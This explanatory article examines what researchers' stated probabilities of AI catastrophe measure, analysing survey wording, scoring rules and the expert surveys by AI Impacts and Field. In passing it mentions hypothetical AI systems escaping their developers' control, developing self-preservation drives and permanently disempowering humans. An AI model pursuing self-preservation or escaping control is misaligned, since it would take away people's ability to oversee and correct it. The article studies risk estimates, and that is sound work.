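# What researchers' stated probabilities of AI catastrophe actually measure

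## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe is

AI researchers, forecasters and public figures often put a percentage on the chance that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. People informally call this percentage p(doom), short for "probability of doom". They give it in interviews, surveys, forecasting tournaments and social media posts, usually without defining "doom" or giving a time frame.

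Published probabilities of AI catastrophe cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the probability at effectively zero, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts it at 99%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, started from these two estimates and surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why such experts disagree. The answers fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while the other expects advanced systems to act as agents and develop drives such as self-preservation. So part of the gap is disagreement about what advanced AI will be like. It is hard to say how large that part is, because Field measured agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and only about one in ten of the people invited replied.

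Another part of the gap may exist because LeCun and Yampolskiy are answering different questions. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, the host asks for the probability that superintelligent AI will destroy human civilization, and Yampolskiy first responds, "What's the timeframe?" Fridman offers a hundred years. Instead of giving a number, Yampolskiy argues that people would have to write the most complex software ever on the first try, with no bugs, and keep it free of bugs for a century. The "99.99" in the episode comes from Fridman's introduction. Yampolskiy's own claim is conditional. He sees no good long-term outcome if people create general superintelligence, and his bad outcomes include one where humans live on safely but decide nothing, like animals in a zoo. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports LeCun's position that any guess is a wild one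 but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This compares doom with another event of unknown probability and gives no date. The two men surely disagree, but the difference between their figures doesn't measure how much.

### Credence and frequency

The word "probability" has two common meanings. A frequency is the share of cases in which something happens. For example, an insurer might count crashes among many drivers and find that 2% of drivers crash each year. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in an event thinks it is about as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with ten red balls and ninety white ones. To be consistent, a person's credences in an event and in its opposite must add up to 1. Their credence in extinction also can't be higher than their credence in "extinction or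 permanent disempowerment", since the second includes the first.

AI catastrophe has never happened, and there is no set of similar planets on which to count how often it does, so it has no frequency of its own. A forecaster can borrow a frequency from past cases that seem similar (a reference class), but choosing the cases is itself a judgement. A stated probability of AI catastrophe is therefore a credence, or degree of belief. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling", according to Axios. Hinton can consistently say this and give a figure, because a gut feeling can be a credence, though a number can describe it only if the feeling is steady enough.

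Some writers doubt that even this much is possible. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for the most advanced AI systems, draws on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 account of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. It also draws on what John Kay and Mervyn King called "radical uncertainty" in 2020, in which people cannot even think of all the relevant events. Yampolskiy similarly argues that squirrels planning to kill humans would think of some methods, but never the methods humans could come up with.

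This objection is strongest against anyone who builds a number by listing routes to disaster and adding up their probabilities. It is weaker against a probability assigned directly to the outcome, because "no humans are alive in 2100" is a clear description whatever the route. Still, a person who cannot list the routes has little to keep their estimate stable, so it will probably drift. Refusing to give numbers also has a drawback. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that protection against extreme risks is expensive, so someone has to set priorities, which means estimating probabilities at some point.

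### Calibration and the Brier score

A credence is a fact about a person, but other people can check a large enough set of credences against what happens. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given 10% happen about 10% of the time, events given 70% happen about 70% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. A single forecast is almost no evidence about calibration, since an event given 10% can happen without the forecaster having made an error. Forecasting skill also requires more than calibration. Someone who gives every day of the year the same chance of rain, equal to the yearly average, is well calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

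The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For a yes-or-no question, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Lower is better. Suppose Ana gives 10% to a company releasing a product by July and Ben gives 40%. The company does not release it. Ana scores 0.1² = 0.01 and Ben scores 0.4² = 0.16. Had the release gone ahead, Ana would have scored 0.9² = 0.81 and Ben 0.6² = 0.36. A forecaster's final score is the average over many questions. (Karger and colleagues use a version that doubles these figures, so that the worst score is 2 instead of 1.)

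The rule gives people a reason to be honest. If Ana believes the probability is 10%, her expected score from saying so is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. If she says 20% to look more worried than she is, her expected score rises to 0.10, which is worse. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

Squared-error scoring barely distinguishes between small probabilities, which are the subject of much of the argument about AI. When an event fails to happen, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001 and one who said 0.1% scores 0.000001, so the scores hardly differ even though the forecasts differ by a factor of ten. For this reason, Karger and colleagues prefer a logarithmic rule for existential risks, which takes the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Under this rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity,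 which no later scores can offset.

Neither scoring rule can evaluate p(doom) estimates in time to be useful. After extinction, nobody would be left to calculate the scores. If humanity survived to 2100, the scores would come too late, and an estimate of 1% would score only slightly better than one of 10%.

### The parts of a complete question

A credence is a degree of belief in a particular claim, so the number means little until the question fully specifies that claim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says a single figure for extinction can be informative if readers know what outcome it covers, by what date, on what evidence, and how it assumes people will be using AI. Without that background, the paper warns, a precise-looking figure can hide large differences between assessments. The question should specify the event, its cause, the date, any condition to assume, and the format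 of the answer.

A probability depends heavily on how the event is defined. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) gives an example from ordinary regulation, where the probability that one interaction with an AI system causes harm may be low, but the probability that at least one interaction causes harm during the year is much higher. If each interaction has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm and people use the system ten million times, some harm is nearly certain.

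The question needs to specify how AI causes the catastrophe. A terrorist might use AI to design a pathogen, or an AI system might escape its developers' control. Axios counts both as doom. A respondent who worries mainly about terrorists will give a very different number if the question covers only AI systems escaping control.

The stated probability also depends on the time period. Someone who thinks the risk is a constant 0.5% a year would give about 5% for a decade and about 39% for a century.

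Conditions may cause the most confusion. Isaac King's essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists several meanings of the term, including the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches humans in all areas), or shortly after the arrival of superintelligence, which would far exceed humans. The last two assume the technology arrives. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of ever arriving, and a 50% chance of causing disaster if it does, can truthfully answer "50%" when asked about the risk if superintelligence arrives and "10%" when asked about the overall risk, ignoring other routes to disaster.

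The answer format includes whether people write in any number or choose a range. Figures are hard to compare when several parts differ at once. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) polled the audience at a Harvard event with a question adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The new version added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges to choose from. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with a median of 5% among the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, the wording and format had changed, and AI had progressed for more than two years, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference is due to each.

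The statement "my p(doom) is 10%" gives a number and hints at a cause, but it doesn't specify the event, the date or the condition, or whether the speaker chose 10% freely or picked it from a list. The speaker might mean a 10% chance that runaway AI kills every human within ten years, or might make the far less alarming claim that, if anyone ever builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance that humans eventually lose control of their future.

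Public statements differ in this way. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected several prominent people's views. The table breaks four of those views, as Axios reported them, into parts.

| Speaker | Number | Outcome | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction | within the next decade | none given |
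| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | none given | none given |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | none given |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board member | none given | permanent loss of control, after which most people could die | none given | superintelligence built without more robust alignment |

"Alignment" here means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Hubinger's statement is the most complete. Amodei's figure is more than twice Hubinger's lower bound, but Amodei is not necessarily more worried, because the future could go very badly without everyone dying, and it could take more than ten years to go badly.

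### Extinction, disempowerment and mass death

People conflate three outcomes when they use the word "doom". Extinction means no humans are left. Permanent disempowerment means humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. Mass death needs a threshold, and forecasting studies on this subject usually define a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of living people within five years.

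Existential catastrophe covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. It uses "catastrophic" only for harms that reach roughly 10% of the world's population but allow recovery, and it counts people affected, not only people killed. Mass unemployment could qualify under that definition, but it would be a global catastrophe in the forecasters' sense only if it also killed people on a huge scale.

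Suppose an AI-designed virus kills a billion people in a year and the survivors rebuild. Killing about 12% of humanity is a global catastrophe, but it is neither extinction nor an existential catastrophe. Yampolskiy's zoo is an existential catastrophe but not a global one, because everyone is alive and perhaps comfortable, but humans never get to decide anything again. Thresholds can also exclude events that most people would call doom. Karger and colleagues describe a great-power war in the 2030s that kills at least 600 million people, about ten times the toll of the Second World War. A toll of 600 million would not count as a global catastrophe, because it is only about 7% of the people now alive.

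The 2023 researcher survey put two of these outcomes into one question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reproduces the wording, which asks for the probability that advances in AI cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who thinks extinction very unlikely and permanent disempowerment quite likely can give the same answer as one who thinks the opposite.

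### When a number measures a belief

A stated probability should pass the same kind of test as a bathroom scale before anyone treats it as a measurement of what a person believes. A scale is a measuring instrument because its reading is the same in the kitchen as in the bathroom, rises when you pick up a suitcase, and can be checked against a known weight.

A stated probability should be the same whether a form asks for a percentage or for odds of one in so many, because the person's belief about AI is the same either way. People often fail to be this consistent. Karger and colleagues warn that forecasters often make the mistake of giving a set of outcomes a lower probability than the total they give to the separate outcomes that make it up. They also note that people may ignore near-zero probabilities until a question draws attention to them, and then give them too much weight, so the answer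 is partly a product of being asked.

A stated probability should change when relevant features of the question change. Extinction by 2100 must be at least as likely as extinction by 2035, and anyone who sees a real risk in the later decades should consider it clearly more likely. Someone who answers 10% to both, and 10% again for any existential catastrophe at any time, is probably using "10%" to mean "I take this seriously". Axios suggests that inside AI laboratories the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Such an answer is useful information about the person, but it is not a credence of 0.1 in a particular event. Consistency alone is therefore little evidence of a credence, because someone using the number as a slogan would also repeat it.

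It should be possible, at least in principle, to check the number. If the question is whether a visible event will happen by a set date, people can wait until then and apply a scoring rule. For extinction, they can only check indirectly, by seeing whether the same person's short-range forecasts about AI come true and whether the person's answers to related questions fit together. Karger and colleagues think consistency checks are especially valuable where evidence of accuracy is hard to get, as it is for extreme events with probabilities near zero. These checks can reveal contradictions, but they can't show that a consistent person is right. LeCun, who puts the probability near zero, and Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, could both be perfectly consistent.

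## Mass surveys of AI researchers

The claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran this survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions. The 2023 wave, with 2,778 respondents, was the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the two later waves in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in October 2025.

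Katja Grace, who leads the project, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she ran a fourth wave in 2024, with results "coming soon", but none appear to have come out. The newest figures therefore date from October 2023, about three years ago, and AI has changed a great deal since.

### Who answered, and for what reward

For the 2023 wave, the team looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found 18,459 working email addresses, and 15% of those people answered at least one question. For the 2022 wave, they had contacted a random half of the researchers who had published the previous year at only two of the conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people, or 17%, responded. The change in who was eligible probably doesn't matter much, because the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held much the same views as the full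 sample.

Respondents in 2023 received $50, or an equivalent gift card or donation, for a questionnaire that took a median of about 16 minutes. The team first offered the money to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%, then extended the offer to everyone when the group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate. The fee did not depend on what respondents answered or how accurate they were, so they had no financial reason to think hard about their estimates or to distort them.

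Each person received a random selection of the questions, which kept the questionnaire short. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so the smaller samples on individual questions are not a sign that people skipped them, as some critics have thought. Random assignment also makes it possible to test the effect of wording. If two random groups receive different wordings of a question, their beliefs should be the same on average, so any difference in their answers beyond what chance would explain is due to the wording.

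### Four questions about the worst outcomes

Almost every respondent answered two questions about disaster. In one, they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

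The other question asked directly for the probability of human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Each person saw one of three wordings. The first asked about "future AI advances" causing this outcome. The second asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it. The third added "within the next 100 years" to the first.

| 2023 question | n | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
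|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The mean for the first wording, 16.2%, is more than three times the median of 5%. If nine researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 75%, for example, the median would be 5%, but the three highest answers would pull the mean up to about 16%. The real answers must be similarly skewed. Half of the respondents gave 5% or less, so they contribute at most 2.5 points to the mean, and the other half must average at least 27%. Summarizing the result as "researchers think the risk is 5%" reports only the median and leaves out a large group who think the risk is several times higher.

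The answers also seem to bunch at round numbers. In the January 2024 preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the width of the middle half of the answers for each of the three wordings. It was 19 points for the first, which fits a range of 1% to 20%, 29 points for the second (1% to 30%), and 19.9 points for the third (0.1% to 20%). If people mostly choose from a short menu such as 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50, then "5%" covers everyone whose real view is between about 2% and 8%.

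A more worrying possibility is that people who write 5% mean something tiny, such as 0.01%, and aren't used to small probabilities. Grace finds this implausible, since someone who meant 0.01% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1. Her argument seems right, at least as a defence of the median, though she accepts that many of the zeros and ones might stand for small fractions of a percent.

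The direct questions combine extinction with disempowerment, so the answers can't show how likely respondents think extinction alone is. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments, and Grace thinks the share for extinction itself may be low.

Grace and colleagues call the answers to the four questions "mostly consistent", which is true of the medians but not the means. An "extremely bad" outcome should include extinction, permanent disempowerment and anything else as severe, so its probability should be at least as high as theirs. The five-outcome question also assumed that very powerful AI arrives, which should raise the probability for anyone who doubts that it will. Yet the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, against 14% to 19% for the direct questions, and largely the same people answered both kinds. A few of them might regard permanent disempowerment as merely bad,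 or even as fine. But the format more likely explains much of the gap, because people who must divide 100% among five outcomes have to consider the good ones along with the bad.

### Why the narrower question drew the higher median

Losing control of AI systems is one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the second wording describes a narrower event than the first, and its probability can't be higher. But in both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 10% for the narrower event and 5% for the broader one. No researcher saw both wordings, so the inconsistency is between the answers of two random groups, not within any one person's answers.

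After the 2022 wave, Grace suggested that the higher median for the narrower event might be an accident. Different people answered the two questions, and the median happens to lie close to the divide between 5% and 10%. If the middle one of the nine imaginary researchers says 10% instead of 5%, the median doubles, while the mean rises by only about half a percentage point. In the real survey, 47% of respondents gave at least 10% to the broader event and 51% gave at least 10% to the narrower one. That four-point difference was enough to double the median because so few answers lie between 5% and 10%.

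Grace's explanation accounts for the size of the gap between the medians, but probably not for the whole effect. If the groups differed only by chance, their means should be close together. The means were 16.2% and 19.4%, a gap of 3.2 points. Given the size of the groups and the spread of their answers, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points, so the gap is about 2.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The 2022 groups were much smaller, with 149 and 162 people, and their means of 15.7% and 20.5% differ by about 1.8 standard errors. That would be weak evidence by itself, but the difference is in the same direction.

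So the wording probably raised the answers a little. Naming a mechanism may make a disaster easier to picture. Some people may also have read the narrower question as asking how likely extinction is if humans can't control advanced AI, and that probability could reasonably be higher than the overall risk. The survey data can't separate these explanations. The effect is small compared with the disagreement among researchers, whose answers to the first wording had a standard deviation of 23 points.

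The 100-year wording produced more consistent answers. Its mean was 1.8 points below that of the same question without a deadline, as logic requires, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Taken at face value, the two means imply that researchers place nearly 90% of the risk within the next century. That is a sensible view for people who expect human-level AI within decades, but the means would also be close if many respondents barely noticed the deadline.

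The questions about dates check more directly how carefully people handled probabilities. At least once, 206 of 2,752 respondents gave a milestone a lower chance of being reached by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. The team removed those answers. More than nine in ten respondents avoided this mistake, but avoiding it takes very little care.

### A steady 5% while the dates moved

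In 2016, the combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being feasible by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey, but by autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. These dates average over two randomised wordings of the question, which produced quite different answers. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in all three waves.

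This might be reasonable. Respondents had to assume that the technology will exist, so its date matters only if it affects how things turn out. A researcher who thinks the danger lies in the nature of the technology can bring the date forward by 13 years without changing their estimate of the risk. But a researcher who thinks making AI safe will take decades should have become more worried when the expected date moved 13 years closer. Many may have, but other news may have reassured them, since there were also widely signed letters about AI risk and the first serious moves towards regulation in 2023.

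A less flattering reading is that many people say "5%" to mean "I take this seriously", and would keep saying it however much their expected dates changed.

Opinion may have shifted between 2022 and 2023 even though the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. So many people choose 5% that many answers can change on either side of it without moving the median. Answers to the direct questions held steady in both median and mean. The mean for "future AI advances" went from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for loss of control went from 20.5% to 19.4%.

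The 5% median is also less consistent across surveys than it appears from AI Impacts' own series. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML about the same five outcomes, and 524 took part. Grace and colleagues report that the respondents' median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

The 100-year wording could settle more of this than the other wordings. If human-level AI arrives 13 years sooner, people will be exposed to it for 13 more years before the deadline, so the probability should rise even for someone who thinks the danger doesn't depend on when the technology arrives. AI Impacts first used that wording in 2023, so the answers can't be compared over time until a later wave is published.

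### The critics' case

Press coverage of the 5% figure annoyed some of the researchers invited to take the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected their complaints about the survey's wording, funding and choice of participants.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to those that told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence will be built. But of the four questions about the worst outcomes, only the five-outcome question made that assumption, and it produced the lowest mean, so any upward effect of the assumption was outweighed by something else.

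Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey invites speculation about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. This is a good reason not to treat the answers as estimates of one well-defined event, but it is less convincing as an explanation for high numbers. Respondents gave higher answers to the one wording that named a mechanism, and only slightly lower answers to the one with a deadline.

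Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully. He is surely right, since the whole questionnaire took about 15 minutes and nobody had to justify a number. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace doesn't really dispute this. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she calls the forecasts rough estimates but argues that they are still useful, because people often used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Quick guesses can refute that claim, but they are too rough to support a precise figure.

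Critics point out that AI Impacts has received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI among the main threats to humanity. The journal paper lists Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders. Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it went to respondents to reduce bias. The anonymised answers are also public, so anyone can check the arithmetic. The funders' outlook could still have influenced which questions the team thought worth asking, though the survey covered more than the headlines about it did. It asked about eleven worrying scenarios, and the spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% of those asked saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

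### The people who did not reply

The most serious doubt is about the 85% who never answered. If their opinions differ from those of the people who did, the results suffer from non-response bias, which a large sample doesn't fix. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she generally does when strangers email her asking for work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people and people who want to be heard. She also notes that the team left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

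Self-selection may partly explain the Harvard audience's high answers, which averaged 50.5% in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*. AI Impacts tried to avoid self-selection by describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress".

Grace's reply convincingly addresses the possible bias from people who started the survey but didn't finish it. About 15% of those who opened the survey answered nothing, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. She calculates that the medians would still be 5% even in a worst case where the least worried 5% dropped out and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question.

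The effect of people who never opened the survey is harder to estimate, because their views are unknown. Grace and colleagues compared public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. Researchers who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, which supports Mitchell's suspicion about seniority. Their lower response rate doesn't seem to have changed the result much, though. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that 59% of these highly cited respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The figure was 48% for respondents who had spent 20 years or more in their field.

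Grace's best argument is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Concern about extinction can hardly have drawn these respondents to the survey, so people already worried about it did not create the headline figure. But the argument leaves out people who have thought about the subject, consider it nonsense and delete the email. Dietterich read the questions and declined to answer because of them, which shows that people do decline for reasons of opinion. In 2024 Grace gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't taken part. Only 12 did, two of whom cited the consequences they expected such research to have.

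A small difference in response rates would be enough to change the headline result. Suppose that exactly half of the invited researchers would give an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If that half responded at a rate of about 17% and the less worried half at about 13%, then 58% of respondents would give at least 5%, which matches the survey result. Any larger difference would mean that the median among all invited researchers is below 5%. Response rates differed by more than four points between highly cited researchers and others, so a four-point gap between more and less worried researchers is plausible.

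Response bias is much less of a threat to the broader conclusion that many people who publish at the main AI conferences put the risk from AI advances at 10% or more. If these researchers were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would still make up about 31% of the invited population, compared with 47% of the sample. The bias would have to be extreme for them to be only a small minority.

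### Field's survey of the beliefs behind the numbers

AI Impacts' figures show how much researchers disagree, but not why. In the 2023 data, respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of advanced AI gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. Thinking about the subject may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may think about it more.

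Field measured what experts know about AI safety and which claims about AI they accept. He emailed 1,090 people. Most were NeurIPS authors, and the rest included about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 of his own LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from the fellowship programme that supported his work. Of the 111 who took part, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. His results explain the kind of disagreement behind p(doom) figures, but they can't be matched to particular figures because he reports no probabilities.

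Many of these experts barely knew the vocabulary of AI safety. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. This idea is central to most arguments that AI could become dangerous without anyone intending it, yet 63% of respondents had never come across the term or had only heard of it, and 58% said the same of "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 2% were that unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method. But about 41% were that unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a more specialised term from ordinary machine learning, so some of the ignorance is what you would expect in any field with many branches.

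Field's two clusters, the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" perspectives, are patterns of correlation. Respondents with "tool" beliefs also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, while those with "agent" beliefs tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The "tool" group also wanted AGI sooner.

The clusters are less distinct than their labels suggest. While 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The two figures total 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The statements are compatible, since someone could think that the risk is 2%, that this is alarmingly high, and that public figures who say 50% are exaggerating.

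Field suspects that a good deal of scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. The sample also included a few safety researchers, who naturally know the terms and worry about the risks, and in a survey this small they could produce much of the pattern by themselves.

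An experiment within the survey tested more directly whether sceptics were only missing the arguments. Each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random, and then rated the same statements again. One text was the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of why advanced AI might be hard to align, and another was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. If sceptics only lacked the arguments, Russell's text should have moved them more than the news article did. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. The extracts were short and only 87 people remained after the reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

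## Experiments that change only the question

When AI Impacts asked a question that named loss of control as the cause of a disaster, researchers' average answer rose by about three percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, found a far larger effect when it asked members of the public about human extinction in two ways. Their typical answer to one version was more than half a million times their answer to the other.

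### Five percent and one in 15 million

In 2022 the institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside a forecasting tournament for experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in such tournaments). The graduates were largely from the UK and the US, according to Williams, who wrote about the project with the institute. The graduates' median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

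The institute then surveyed the same sample again with a new form. The form listed ten example events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

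None of those examples was about AI, yet the second AI figure is 600,000 times smaller than the first. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, while a 1-in-30-million chance amounts to about 270.

The relative size of the two risks changed much less. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for total risk when people answered in percentages, and half of it when they answered in odds. This suggests that they had some idea of how AI compares with other dangers but very little idea of what probability to give either, although a ratio of medians isn't any one person's opinion.

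Both answers look doubtful as measures of what people really believed, though the 5% is at least repeatable. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the US and China, and the American participants also gave a median of 5% for this century. But the same participants thought the chance would need to be around 30% before preventing extinction became the very highest priority. Some of them may rank priorities by something other than expected deaths, and others may use "5%" to mean "unlikely".

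The 1-in-15-million answer has a different problem. It was the median answer for extinction from every cause together, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, yet it is about half the chance of a supernova close enough to Earth to cause significant biological effects. *The Improbability Scale*, a proposal for describing small probabilities to the public, lists a yearly chance of such a supernova that adds up to roughly 1 in 8 million from 2022 to 2100. The supernova might well leave survivors, so the two numbers don't strictly contradict each other, but it is hard to believe that many people reached the median answer by thinking about the causes of extinction.

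### Four versions of the question

The institute changed both the answer format and the examples. To separate their effects, researchers would have to assign people at random to four versions of the question, one for each combination of format and examples. The institute's results for extinction caused by AI cover only two of these versions.

| | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | median 2% | no result |
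| "1 in X" | no result | median 1 in 30 million |

If people who saw the examples but answered in percentages still said about 2%, and people who answered in "1 in X" form without examples said about 1 in 30 million, the format would be responsible. If those two results were swapped, the examples would be responsible. If both missing groups answered about 1 in 39,000, each change would have lowered the answer by a factor of about 775, and the two factors would multiply to the full 600,000. If both groups stayed near 2%, the answer would fall only when the two changes were combined.

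Random assignment would remove another problem. Everyone in the institute's study answered in percentages first. Someone who then gets the same question again, next to examples of very rare events, may reasonably conclude that the researchers thought the first answer was too high.

Both explanations are plausible. People mostly see percentages in weather forecasts and election coverage, where they run from about 5 to 95, and long odds in lotteries. So "0.1%" sounds tiny while "1 in 1,000" sounds worrying, and a person who wants to say "very unlikely" needs a much smaller number in odds than in percentages. On the other hand, a list of examples that includes lightning deaths and future presidents shows people how small a probability can be. A useful test would keep the "1 in X" format but give only common examples, such as rolling a five with a die. If answers still fell to one in many millions,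 the rare examples couldn't be the cause.

The institute has tried something similar, which its research director, Ezra Karger, described in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). His team removed the lowest-probability examples from the list and asked members of the public again. Several chose the lowest number still on the list. So the examples affect at least some people's answers, though we can't tell from this how much of the 600,000 they account for. Karger thinks these people may be badly calibrated, or may be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, their answers put AI extinction at the bottom of a list and contain almost no information about its probability.

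Examples can also improve estimates. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed below 1 in a million. Karger then told her that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, and raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the right answer at around 1 in 50,000. He acknowledged that one guess proves little, but in this case an example of a rare event raised the estimate and made it more accurate.

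### Anchoring and the space below 1%

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the idea famous in a 1974 article, *Judgment under Uncertainty*. In their best-known experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 in front of each participant. The participant first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number in front of them and adjust it too little.

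Everyone could see that the wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations, but the chance of dying from lightning can teach people what a probability of 1 in 300,000 is like. When they change their answers after seeing it, the change may be partly anchoring and partly learning. The result of the follow-up with the shorter list looks more like anchoring, since removing a few rare events gives nobody a reason to think AI is more dangerous.

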